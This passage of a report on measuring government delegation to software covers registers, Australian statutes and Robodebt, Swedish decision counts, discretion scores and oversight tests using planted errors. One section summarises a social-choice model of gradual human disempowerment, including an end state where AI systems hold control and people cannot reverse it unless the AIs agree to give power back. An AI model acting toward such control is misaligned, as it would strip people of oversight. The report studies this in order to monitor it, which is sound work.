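The researchers tested both platforms against a 2025 proposal by Lorenz for a national register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They turned the proposal's goals into checklists and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, not fulfilled or impossible to check from outside. Both platforms did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's name and purpose, but badly on risks. MaKI's fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers examined. They also found no systems from the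 Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI.

The checklists give every item the same weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge this, and their individual findings are more informative than the overall scores.

MaKI started in January 2025 with 46 systems in operation and had 115 in May 2026. Another 205 were at other stages, from planning to decommissioning. Participation is voluntary, so the increase, like that in the Dutch register, may partly reflect late reporting. Lorenz also noticed that some applications appear on several German platforms under different names, so adding up the platforms' totals would count them more than once.

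Lorenz's proposed register would help with this kind of comparison because it would store every version of a record with two dates, one for when a change took effect and one for when somebody entered it. If an office reported in 2026 a system that it had used since 2019, an analyst could count it from 2019. The register would include only systems that are or have been in use, so abandoned plans would not add to the total.

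### Appearance and use

Other researchers support Cath and Jansen's charge that registers can become "ethics theater." Peljto and colleagues cite work by Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who argue that disclosure is open to manipulation when a system's provider controls what others can see. The office that fills in a register usually runs the system itself, and nobody has to check its answers independently. Kemper and Kolkman add that transparency leads to accountability only if a critical audience can understand the information and act on it.

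In Nieuwenhuizen's study of the Dutch register, regulators and civil society groups told her that the information was of limited use. The German and Australian findings suggest a similar problem, since an empty assessment field or a copied sentence can satisfy a formal requirement without helping anyone question a decision.

There is better evidence that registers are useful inside government. Nieuwenhuizen called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because of its disciplining effect on civil servants, and Van Vliet and colleagues reported similar findings from six Dutch public organisations. Peljto and colleagues conclude from this research that registers work better for internal management than for public scrutiny.

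The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an office can learn from filling in a form that is of little use to the public. The critics are right that a published list is not evidence of effective oversight, but registers also give outsiders something to check. Weatherall and colleagues could not have shown which agencies avoided the question of human oversight if the agencies had not been required to publish an answer.

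The internal benefit is smaller where officials copy their answers, as they did with suppliers' descriptions in the Dutch register. Copying also occurs in Australia, where ANU Cybernetics classified none of the health department's statement as original in June 2026.

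## Other ways of measuring delegation: statutes, audits and formal models

Researchers can also study delegation without a register. They can count the laws that let software decide, count the decisions it makes, score how much choice a law leaves open, or model who can determine an outcome. Australia has figures on the laws, and Sweden on the decisions. The scoring method comes from research on the US Congress, and the most developed model of influence comes from RAND, an American research organisation.

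### Counting legal permission in Australia

Australian laws often give a power to a named person, such as a minister or the secretary who heads a department. To let a computer program exercise that power, Parliament generally adds a section to the law. An early example is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which dates from 2001. It begins "The Secretary may arrange for the use, under the Secretary's control, of computer programs" and covers any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision made by the program legally counts as the secretary's own.

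The best official count of laws that authorise automated decisions is in the Australian Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Its desktop review found 46 instances in primary legislation, in areas including welfare, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, listed 35 Acts. Both counts date from the same year, so the difference probably reflects how each team searched, not growth. Jobberns and Guihot also write of at least 35 authorised agencies, but the number of agencies is likely to be lower than the number of Acts, because two of the Acts they quote deal with child support and give the power to the same secretary.

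This approach needs only published laws, and anyone can apply it to past years because each section has a date. After the social security section in 2001, Parliament passed similar ones for pension contributions in 2003, consumer credit in 2009 and child support in 2012. An analyst could graph legal permission for automated decisions over more than two decades, which no register allows.

The graph would be a poor measure of how much software decides, because each section adds one to the count however many decisions it covers. Section 6A covers every decision the secretary can make about social security, while another section might cover only the registration of business names. The count also omits decision support because, as the Attorney-General's Department notes, legislation does not usually spell out automated steps that contribute to a decision without determining it. A fraud score that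 officials nearly always follow could therefore be in use for years without appearing in any Act.

The existence of a section also does not show that Parliament weighed the risks. Jobberns and Guihot read the debates and explanatory documents behind the laws and found that most of the changes had passed with little or no discussion. Governments often put these changes into bills that amended many laws at once. The 2001 bill that introduced section 6A was mainly about recovering debts, and it also added a nearly identical section for family payments.

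#### When software acts without a section

The secretary's formal responsibility for a program's decisions has a practical purpose, because Australian courts have disagreed about whether a result counts as a decision if no person thought about it. In a 2018 tax case, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from an interest charge. Most of the judges held that the tax office had not decided to release him, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision.

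Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. As AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) recounts, he argued that automated systems were challenging the expectation that a decision involves human mental processes, and that several departments already relied on such systems to make decisions in bulk. If the majority's approach applied widely, software that acted without a provision like section 6A might produce letters, debts and refusals that the law did not recognise as decisions. Neither a count of Acts nor a count of decisions under the legal definition would include them.

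#### Robodebt

Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, shows how far practice can differ from what is permitted. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply better evidence, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and use the result to calculate a debt.

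Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly received benefits for the second half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and could produce a debt she did not owe.

Section 6A was about fourteen years old when the scheme began, so a count of Acts would not have shown how greatly the government expanded what software did to people on benefits. It let a program make the secretary's decisions, but the secretary had no power to create a debt from an average alone, so the section could not make the calculation lawful. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt raised in this way was invalid. An analyst who read only the statutes would have found clear permission to automate but nothing about the choice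 to use averaging, which caused the harm.

In 2023, the royal commission that investigated the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to business rules and algorithms. It also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could collect figures that a count of statutes cannot provide, though the commission wanted it to examine technical quality, fairness, bias and usability rather than how much the state delegates.

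#### The reforms up to December 2026

The government agreed to consider both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions, according to its web page *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024, since updated). In August 2025 the department was still planning to use the submissions to shape the new framework. The existing sections remain in force while that work continues.

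From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations bound by the Australian Privacy Principles, which include federal agencies and many companies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies (Metzeling, *Automated Decision-Making*, 2026). The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making, a decision that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests. The policy must name the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds to which programs contribute in this substantial and direct way (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025).

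Agencies will therefore have to separate automated decisions from decision support, which few registers require. The duty also covers any computer program, whereas the transparency statements Australian agencies already publish concern AI. The difference matters because relatively simple rule-based systems produce most of the federal government's automated decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

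An analyst could compare the new privacy policies with the 46 instances of permission. If a law permits automated decisions but the responsible agency discloses none, the permission may be unused. If an agency discloses decisions that programs make alone and no law authorises them, the agency may have started automating them before the law permitted it. The comparison would not give the number of decisions, because agencies have to disclose only the kinds of decisions. It would also leave out decisions about companies. Each agency must judge for itself what is "substantially and directly related" to a decision, a phrase that Johnson Winter Slattery expects organisations to find difficult. American agencies have already interpreted the similar phrase "principal basis" in different ways.

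### Counting decisions in Sweden

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) comes closer to a direct measure of delegation. The Office surveyed central government agencies, and 13 reported how many decisions they made about individuals and companies in 2019.

| Type of decision, 2019 | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 121 million | 82% |
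| Part of an automated process, but not fully automated | 16 million | 11% |
| Outside any automated process | 11 million | 7% |
| **Total** | **148 million** | **100%** |

(The Office gives the totals of 148, 137 and 121 million; the other figures follow from them.)

None of these decisions used AI. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s, mostly by turning legal rules into code. A register limited to AI would therefore have omitted the software behind 121 million decisions.

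The audit also shows that the number of systems reveals little about how many decisions are automated. The 13 agencies had 112 processes with automated decisions. The Social Insurance Agency, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency ran 46 of them (41%) but made 80% of the automated decisions. That is about 2.1 million decisions per process, compared with fewer than 400,000 at the other agencies.

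#### Three kinds of decision

The auditors looked more closely at parental benefit, individuals' annual income tax and learner's permits. Their summary does not give the automated share for each, but it recommends that the Transport Agency consider automating more of the work on learner's permits, which suggests that staff still handled a noticeable part of it.

Separate shares for each type of decision would be much more informative than the total. In an invented example, a country makes 90 million tax decisions a year, 90% of them automatically, and 10 million benefit decisions, 20% of them automatically. The overall share is 83%. If the benefits agency then automates 60% of its decisions, the overall share rises only to 87%. The total would hide a large change for people who depend on benefits, because most of the decisions are about tax.

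Sweden may now have better data for individual benefits. The March 2026 report to the government by the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) has separate sections on machine handling for several benefits, including parental benefit and a housing supplement (Försäkringskassan 2026). Comparable annual figures would show whether software was taking over more of the work on each benefit. But an analyst would first need to check that "machine handling" means the same as the auditors' "fully automated", since a machine can handle part of a case without deciding it.

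The agency expects limits to this growth. Another of its documents discusses a 2026 report by Sweden's social insurance inspectorate. The inspectorate concluded that the agency could automate more steps, but that the wording of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old IT systems limited how many. It also warned that politicians might expect more than agencies could deliver. Försäkringskassan raised no objections. These limits apply mainly to software that follows fixed rules. Systems that can read a doctor's letter might get around the shortage of structured data, but the legal limits would still apply.

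#### What the count leaves out

The 82% covers only 13 Swedish agencies. Municipalities pay social assistance, the benefit of last resort, and some have automated part of that work with help from their national association. Arnelid (2021) studied the association's role from the inside in *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* ("Robot caseworkers in social services"). The audit covered only central government, so it excluded these decisions, even though they affect some of the people with the least money to spare while they wait for an error to be corrected.

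The split between the 121 million and the 16 million also leaves out some delegation. At the three agencies the auditors examined, every case went through the same automatic checks, and common criteria determined which ones staff would handle. So software helped select which applicants a person would look at, even when an official made the final decision.

Conversely, a high automated share does not necessarily mean that officials have lost much discretion. A program that multiplies an income by a tax rate set in law does what a clerk once did with a calculator. The auditors did not treat the share as a warning either. They were examining whether automation was efficient and legally sound, and concluded that it had made decisions faster without raising administrative costs.

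They were more critical of how the agencies checked the results. Staff did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and the agencies monitored fully automated decisions only to a limited extent. Responsibility for the automated processes was sometimes unclear. The count therefore shows how many decisions software made, but an analyst could not reliably adjust it for how many were wrong or how many an official would have changed.

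Cost savings would not be a good substitute for the count because some savings, like some of the hours that GSA counts in the United States, have nothing to do with automation. Administrative costs fell for all three kinds of decision, but the auditors could attribute the fall to automation only for parental benefit.

### Scoring discretion

The Swedish count gives the same weight to a decision that takes arithmetic and one that takes judgement. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed a way to distinguish laws on this point. They scored 257 major laws passed between 1947 and 1992 to explain when the US Congress writes detailed rules itself and when it leaves the details to the executive.

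They divided the summary of each law into its main provisions and counted those that gave an agency authority to make policy. The delegation ratio is that number divided by the total number of provisions. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint the law placed on the agency, such as time limits, spending limits, public hearings, reporting duties and appeals procedures. The constraint ratio is the number of kinds present divided by 14. The two ratios combine into a score for discretion:

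discretion = delegation ratio × (1 − constraint ratio)

Suppose a housing-benefit law has 30 main provisions, and 12 of them leave a decision to the agency, such as how to value savings or what counts as a household. The delegation ratio is 12/30, or 0.4. If the law uses 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, the constraint ratio is 0.5 and the discretion score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If Congress removed all the constraints, the score would double to 0.4. If Congress wrote every detail into the law, the delegation ratio and the score would both be zero, however many constraints remained.

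Using the scores, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress tends to give the executive less discretion when the president belongs to the other party. This finding would not transfer easily to software, which has no party or policy preferences, although its designers and suppliers may have them.

#### From agencies to programs

The formula itself could describe what an agency hands to a program. In place of provisions, an analyst would list the choices needed to settle a claim, for example whether a lodger counts as part of the household or whether to accept a late document. Suppose there are ten such choices and the software settles eight, so the delegation ratio is 0.8. The analyst then draws up a list of eight possible constraints, such as approval by an official, a limit on the size of an award, regular audits and a date on which the permission expires. If the office uses two of them,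 the constraint ratio is 0.25 and the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. (These numbers, like those for the housing-benefit law, are invented.)

The same approach could improve the Australian count. The Attorney-General's Department says that some sections only authorise automation while others include safeguards, and cites a 2024 law on a register of text-message sender names as one of the more complete examples. A count gives that law and section 6A one point each, even though section 6A grants very broad authority with few limits. A discretion score would place section 6A well above a narrower section with many safeguards.

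Analysts could also apply the original formula to each of those laws, to find where permission to automate coincides with wide discretion. In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved, but Jobberns and Guihot point out that sections of the 6A type apply to both discretionary and non-discretionary decisions. The Attorney-General's Department describes the danger that a program will apply criteria rigidly to cases that call for individual judgement. A law that scored high for discretion and had a 6A-type section would be a good place to look for this problem.

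The method has weaknesses that would be worse if it were applied to software. It weights every provision equally, so a rule about the format of a form counts as much as a rule about who can get a benefit. It also counts constraints whether or not they have any effect in practice. If the housing-benefit office in the example adopted four more constraints, its score would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, even if officials approved every recommendation without reading it and nobody acted on the audits.

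Researchers would also have to find the choices before they could score them. Legislators write provisions down, but many of the choices in a program are in its code or settings. The Robodebt legislation, for example, had no provision on averaging. To find the averaging, researchers would have needed the business rules, which the royal commission later recommended opening to experts.

### Modelling who can decide

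In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from the people and systems that take part in a decision instead of the law behind it. They express the idea of gradual disempowerment mathematically, using social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision.

The central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

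For example, a board of five people might award grants by simple majority. Any three members who agree are decisive. Any four are too, but they are not a minimal coalition, because one of them could leave without changing the result. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. The government might then give some of the seats to AI systems.

| Members of the board | Minimal coalitions | Only people | People and AI | Only AI |
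|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout. Only their composition changes, and it changes faster than the share of seats held by people. With one AI system on the board, people still hold 80% of the seats, but the number of minimal coalitions made up only of people has fallen from ten to four. Moon and Boudreaux suggest using their metrics to detect this kind of non-linear change.

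The table treats each AI member as independent. If all the AI members ran on the same supplier's model, they might always vote together, and on a board with two AI members, the pair would need only one person's support to win a vote. An analyst would have to know how the systems behave as well as how many seats they hold.

#### Three pathways

Moon and Boudreaux call giving AI systems seats "AI enfranchisement". Software can be enfranchised without a formal vote. Suppose a benefits office pays a claim only if an official and a program both approve it. The minimal coalition for paying is then the official and the program together, but either can refuse the claim alone. A single figure for all decisions would hide this difference between the program's power to refuse claims and its power to grant them.

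Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. If software took over the work of two of the grants board's five members, any two of the remaining three would be decisive, and there would be three minimal coalitions instead of ten. People would still make every award. If software took over all of the board's work, the program would be the only decisive member.

The third pathway, AI agenda control, is the hardest to observe. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the report, Boudreaux says that AI can shape the options people see without casting a vote, and that people would not know about the options it had excluded. Suppose software reduces 200 grant applications to 20, and a five-person board votes on those. An analyst looking only at the vote would find the same ten all-human coalitions as before. But no majority could award a grant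 to any of the other 180 applicants unless it could reopen the list. The analyst would need to model the shortlisting and the vote as one process to see that the program was part of every coalition that could award a grant.

Amsterdam's Smart Check had this kind of influence over investigations, and a program that ranks options for a minister would have it over policy. Of the approaches described here, only the model can represent administrative and political delegation in the same terms.

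#### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition has only one member, social choice theorists call the member a dictator. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this end state.

A single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice is not necessarily alarming in itself. A board of five people that requires unanimity has one, made up of all five members. So an analyst also has to ask who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux considers an end state in which AI systems are in control, and gives several reasons why people might be unable to reverse it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from many connected institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first of these depends directly on the structure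 of coalitions. The loss of skills is closer to what Wuttke and colleagues call dependency, and an office could lose skills long before software had any formal power.

#### From formal power to practice

Moon and Boudreaux write that the erosion of agency is "measurable across domains". Their model defines what to measure, but someone still has to collect the data, which is fairly easy for a board with written voting rules and harder for a benefits office. A caseworker who may override a program's recommendation is formally decisive by herself, however often she does so. A metric based on formal rules would therefore give the same result for an office where caseworkers override half of the recommendations and one where they override none.

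Boudreaux's warning signs would help to separate them. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether a system's authority covers one task or many. Registers mostly don't collect this information, so the model does not remove the need for better data from public offices.

RAND is working on "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These audits would assess likely effects in advance, whereas the Swedish auditors counted decisions that agencies had already made. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tracking the human share of decisive coalitions over time, considering a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas, and testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making if necessary. A single office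 could run such a test by switching off its program for a week and seeing how many claims its staff could settle correctly, though it would have to protect claimants from the delays.

### An index and a dashboard

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring AI's influence across society with a composite indicator of how power is distributed among the groups that build, control and are affected by AI. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do.

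The index would have four main components. The bases of power are the resources an actor can draw on, and the means are the ways it uses them. The scope is the range of matters it can influence, and the degree is how strongly it can influence them. For instance, a software supplier to a benefits ministry might have a large base of power in its data centres and use its contract terms as a means. Its scope might be limited to one benefit, but its degree of power could be high if the ministry had no other way to pay claimants.

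Kim and colleagues measure the power of actors, not of algorithms, so their index would measure something different from a delegation share. If a ministry replaced a supplier's program with one written by its own staff, the supplier would lose power, and the index could register that loss. The delegation share would stay the same, because software would make as many decisions as before. A ministry might also raise the delegation share by automating many more decisions with its own software, without giving any outside company more power.

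The index is still a concept, so it contains no government data yet. Kim and colleagues follow a handbook with ten steps for building an index, and their paper concentrates on the first, a theoretical framework. They recommend deciding what the index should contain through a process inspired by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panel would include people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society. Registers that list suppliers, as Canada's does, could provide some of the data on dependence.

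The panel would also have to agree on how to weight the components. Kim and colleagues admire indices that reduce a complicated subject to one figure, such as the Human Development Index, but they also cite warnings against measuring power as a single number. For example, a combined score might not change if a supplier's scope grew while its degree of influence fell. Publishing the components separately would avoid this problem but lose the simplicity that makes an index popular.

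The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with recent news about business, government and society. It presents the indicators as a way to follow gradual disempowerment. Its introduction includes governance and decision-making among the human roles that AI may take over, but does not identify any government data behind the indicators. Such a site can only display figures that someone else has collected, so it could show the Swedish total for 2019, but not a yearly share of decisions made by software in countries where no agency has counted them.

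## What registers would have to record to measure delegation

A delegation share combines the number of decisions that go through software with how little officials change its output. The version below is an illustration, not an adopted standard. It covers one kind of decision at a time, such as whether to pay a housing benefit claim.

delegation share = sum of (decisions handled by each route × weight) ÷ all decisions of that kind

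A route is a way of reaching a decision. Its weight is 0 if people decide unaided and 1 if the system decides alone. If officials confirm the system's recommendations, the weight is between 0 and 1, and someone has to measure it.

### One million benefit claims

A hypothetical benefits office decides one million claims a year. Its software decides 400,000 alone and recommends results for another 300,000, which officials then confirm. Officials decide the remaining 300,000 themselves.

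To find the middle weight, an auditor slips claims with deliberately wrong recommendations into the officials' ordinary work. The officials catch the error in 30% of these claims and follow the recommendation in the other 70%, so the weight is 0.7.

| Route | Decisions | Weight | Decisions × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | 400,000 | 1 | 400,000 |
| The system recommends and an official confirms | 300,000 | 0.7 | 210,000 |
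| People decide | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | | **610,000** |

The delegation share is 0.61. A register would show two records, one for each program. A count of automated decisions alone would give 0.40.

The weight matters more when software recommends a result in more of the decisions. The table below adds a second invented office, where software decides 100,000 claims alone and recommends a result on 800,000, and people decide the other 100,000.

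| Wrong recommendations that officials catch | Weight | Share in the first office | Share in the second office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The first office delegates more if officials in both offices check carefully, but the second delegates more if they check badly, so an analyst who guessed the weight could rank the two offices in the wrong order.

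A test of moderate size would be precise enough for the first office. If the office caught 60 of 200 planted errors, its true catch rate would probably lie between 24% and 36%, which would put the share between 0.59 and 0.63.

A second group of officials should decide the same 200 claims without any recommendation, because officials would get some of them wrong anyway. If that group gets 90% right, the wrong recommendations have reduced correct decisions from 90% to 30%, a loss of two-thirds. The weight would then be 0.67 and the share 0.60.

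### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate is easier to collect than a catch rate, because case-handling software can log every change an official makes. But a low override rate can mean either that the recommendations are right or that nobody is checking them.

Suppose two offices each receive 300,000 recommendations and override 6,000, or 2%. In the first, the system is wrong in 2% of cases and officials correct every error. In the second, it is wrong in 10% of cases and officials correct only one error in five, so 24,000 people get a wrong result. Planting errors among the recommendations would reveal the difference, because officials would catch close to 100% of them in the first office and close to 20% in the second.

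Frequent agreement doesn't prove reliance either. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive an algorithmic score. In the model, the rate at which a judge agrees with the score is at least as high as her responsiveness to it, and can be higher. For example, a judge might adopt the recommendation automatically in 40% of cases and reach the same result on her own in 80% of the rest. She would then agree with the algorithm in 88% of cases, more than twice as often as she relied on it.

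In one version of the model, judges also respond more to recommendations as more of their cases come with one. If officials behave this way, a pilot covering a tenth of claims would underestimate how much they would rely on the software once it covered every claim.

Studies of real and simulated court decisions show that estimates of delegation can vary widely depending on what is measured. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, includes a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American risk score for defendants awaiting trial, 70% of the time. In a laboratory study in the same review, participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. The 70% figure includes cases in which the judge would have reached the same result anyway, while the 7% figure omits reliance by people who hadn't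 formed their own view before seeing the advice, as may happen with a busy caseworker.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) already uses override data to judge whether human oversight is real. It compares six state and county systems and gives a score of 0 where oversight is absent or nominal, judging "nominal" by how often reviewers are documented as rejecting recommendations. This is better than accepting an agency's description of its own safeguards, but careful staff with a very accurate system would have little to reject, so they could look like staff who approve everything.

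### Experiments on reliance

Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by planting errors. The most recent study to do so, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answer, a checklist marking its five elements as right or wrong, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggested score was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The experiment randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI system, and measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

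When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.59 if they thought it came from AI. That difference is 0.20 points, or 14%, but the estimated effect of the AI label in a regression was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

A teacher who accepted the harsh score unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers therefore left roughly half of the error in place however the score was labelled, which suggests that most of the deference came from seeing a suggested score at all.

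In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) that teachers rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, even though they deferred to it more when it was harsh. Asking officials whether they trust their software would therefore be a poor substitute for testing whether they defer to it. She also cautioned that the study covered one grading task in one country. The checklist made the right grade easy to find, and teachers did not face the time pressure of a real workload.

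An auditor testing a benefits office should plant both wrong refusals and wrong payments, and report the catch rate for each separately. If the auditor planted equal numbers of each, and officials caught 50% of the wrong payments and 10% of the wrong refusals, the overall catch rate of 30% would hide how rarely officials protected claimants.

Training and selection may also affect how people rely on algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with a demographically similar public sample from several countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. A catch rate from the general public would therefore be a poor guide to how trained officials would perform, so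 each office would need its own test.

Officials who know about a test may be unusually alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures show how many participants said they noticed errors, not how many errors they corrected, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Still, an auditor would do better to tell staff that tests take place during the year without saying when.

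The design of the form matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system, some of whom had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. An office that makes caseworkers explain in writing whenever they depart from a suggestion, but not when they approve one, could therefore increase their reliance on the software without changing it. The office should repeat the test whenever it changes the form.

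Officials are selective about which recommendations they follow. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these might catch a planted error that looked odd to them but miss one that confirmed a prejudice, so a fair test needs both kinds of error.

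### Green's critique of human oversight

Many rules depend on people catching a system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies and finds three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

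Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of the three. A nominal check is enough to escape a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Policies on meaningful involvement usually require officials to understand the system and not to rely on it too much, but studies have found that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers and that over-reliance persists after training.

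He also criticizes oversight rules for making poor systems easier to adopt. An agency can advertise software as more objective than its staff, then point to those same staff as the safeguard when critics object. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who had no say in designing or buying the system.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the West Point study came later. But his argument is a good reason not to treat a low delegation share as an achievement. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. These overrides would lower the delegation share, but many defendants would have been better off if the judges had followed the algorithm.

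Green also objects to guidance that treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of automation, because people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. The catch rate avoids part of this problem, since overriding a correct recommendation does not raise it. To show whether officials were replacing good recommendations with worse decisions, the auditor would also have to report how often they rejected correct ones.

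Green proposes replacing rules that assume oversight works with a requirement that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, give evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and obtain public approval before using it. Agencies could gather that evidence by planting errors during a trial to see whether reviewers catch them. The register could then show whether the results held up in daily use.

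### The fields to add

An analyst would need seven additional fields for each kind of decision. Some registers already include parts of these, such as Britain's field for frequency of use and Canada's field for suppliers. The entries below are invented examples for the office with one million claims.

| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 400,000 by the system alone, 300,000 on its recommendation, with approvals and refusals listed separately | Counts each route |
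| Total of that kind | 1,000,000, including claims that people decide | Gives the denominator |
| Power to depart | Officials may reject any recommendation, have about ten minutes per claim and must give written reasons | Shows whether a different result is realistic |
| Override rate | 2% of recommendations; 30% of planted errors caught | Helps set the weight |
| Ability to return to human processing | In the last test, staff without the software decided 8,000 claims in a week instead of the usual 19,000 | Shows dependency |
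| Supplier | Company, product and contract end date | Shows how many offices rely on one firm |
| Dated versions | New model on 1 March, new risk threshold on 9 June | Links changes in the figures to changes in the system |

The total has to come from the office's general statistics, because a record about software will not include claims that never passed through it.

The third field would need more than a statement that officials "may override" the system. In a passage quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), Wagner and colleagues attribute rubber-stamping to a lack of time, context or skills. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that officials need to know they may override the system, must not suffer in their careers for slowing the work down, and should practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong.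 An office could report the average time per claim and whether it penalises slow staff, and an outsider could check both.

Recording whether an office could return to human processing would show which of two offices with the same share depends more on its software, although the formula does not include this information.

### Checking the entries

Auditors could draw a random sample of claims from each route and compare the files with the entries in the register, instead of examining all one million claims. If 40 of 400 sampled files in the "people decide" group contained a software recommendation, about 30,000 of the office's 300,000 claims in that group would belong in the middle group. With the same weight of 0.7, the delegation share would rise from 0.61 to 0.63.

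The software's logs could record whether an official opened the file before approving the result, and how long it stayed open. A long time would not prove that the official read the file, since it can be left open unattended, but thousands of approvals that each took only a few seconds would be hard to reconcile with careful reading.

The planted errors should include faulty data as well as wrong results. In one scenario that de Troya and colleagues developed for Avola, an automatic check against official records fails, the caseworker trusts the output, and an eligible person loses a benefit. An auditor who changed only the final recommendation would not learn whether officials notice such faults.

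Nobody should lose money because of a test. The auditor could use copies of closed claims with altered names, and block any resulting letter or payment before it left the office. The auditor should also choose the errors, because an office that wanted a high catch rate could plant obvious ones.

### Relabelling, cost and secrecy

An office could make itself look less automated by relabeling its decisions. If the invented office had an official approve its 400,000 automated decisions in batches and called them recommendations, its count of automated decisions would drop to zero. But if the official caught only 5% of planted errors, the delegation share would barely change, from 0.61 to 0.59.

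Offices could still manipulate the denominator. The office could bring its share down to 0.51 by adding 200,000 appeals that people decide to the total. Defining each kind of decision by the legal provision behind it would make this harder.

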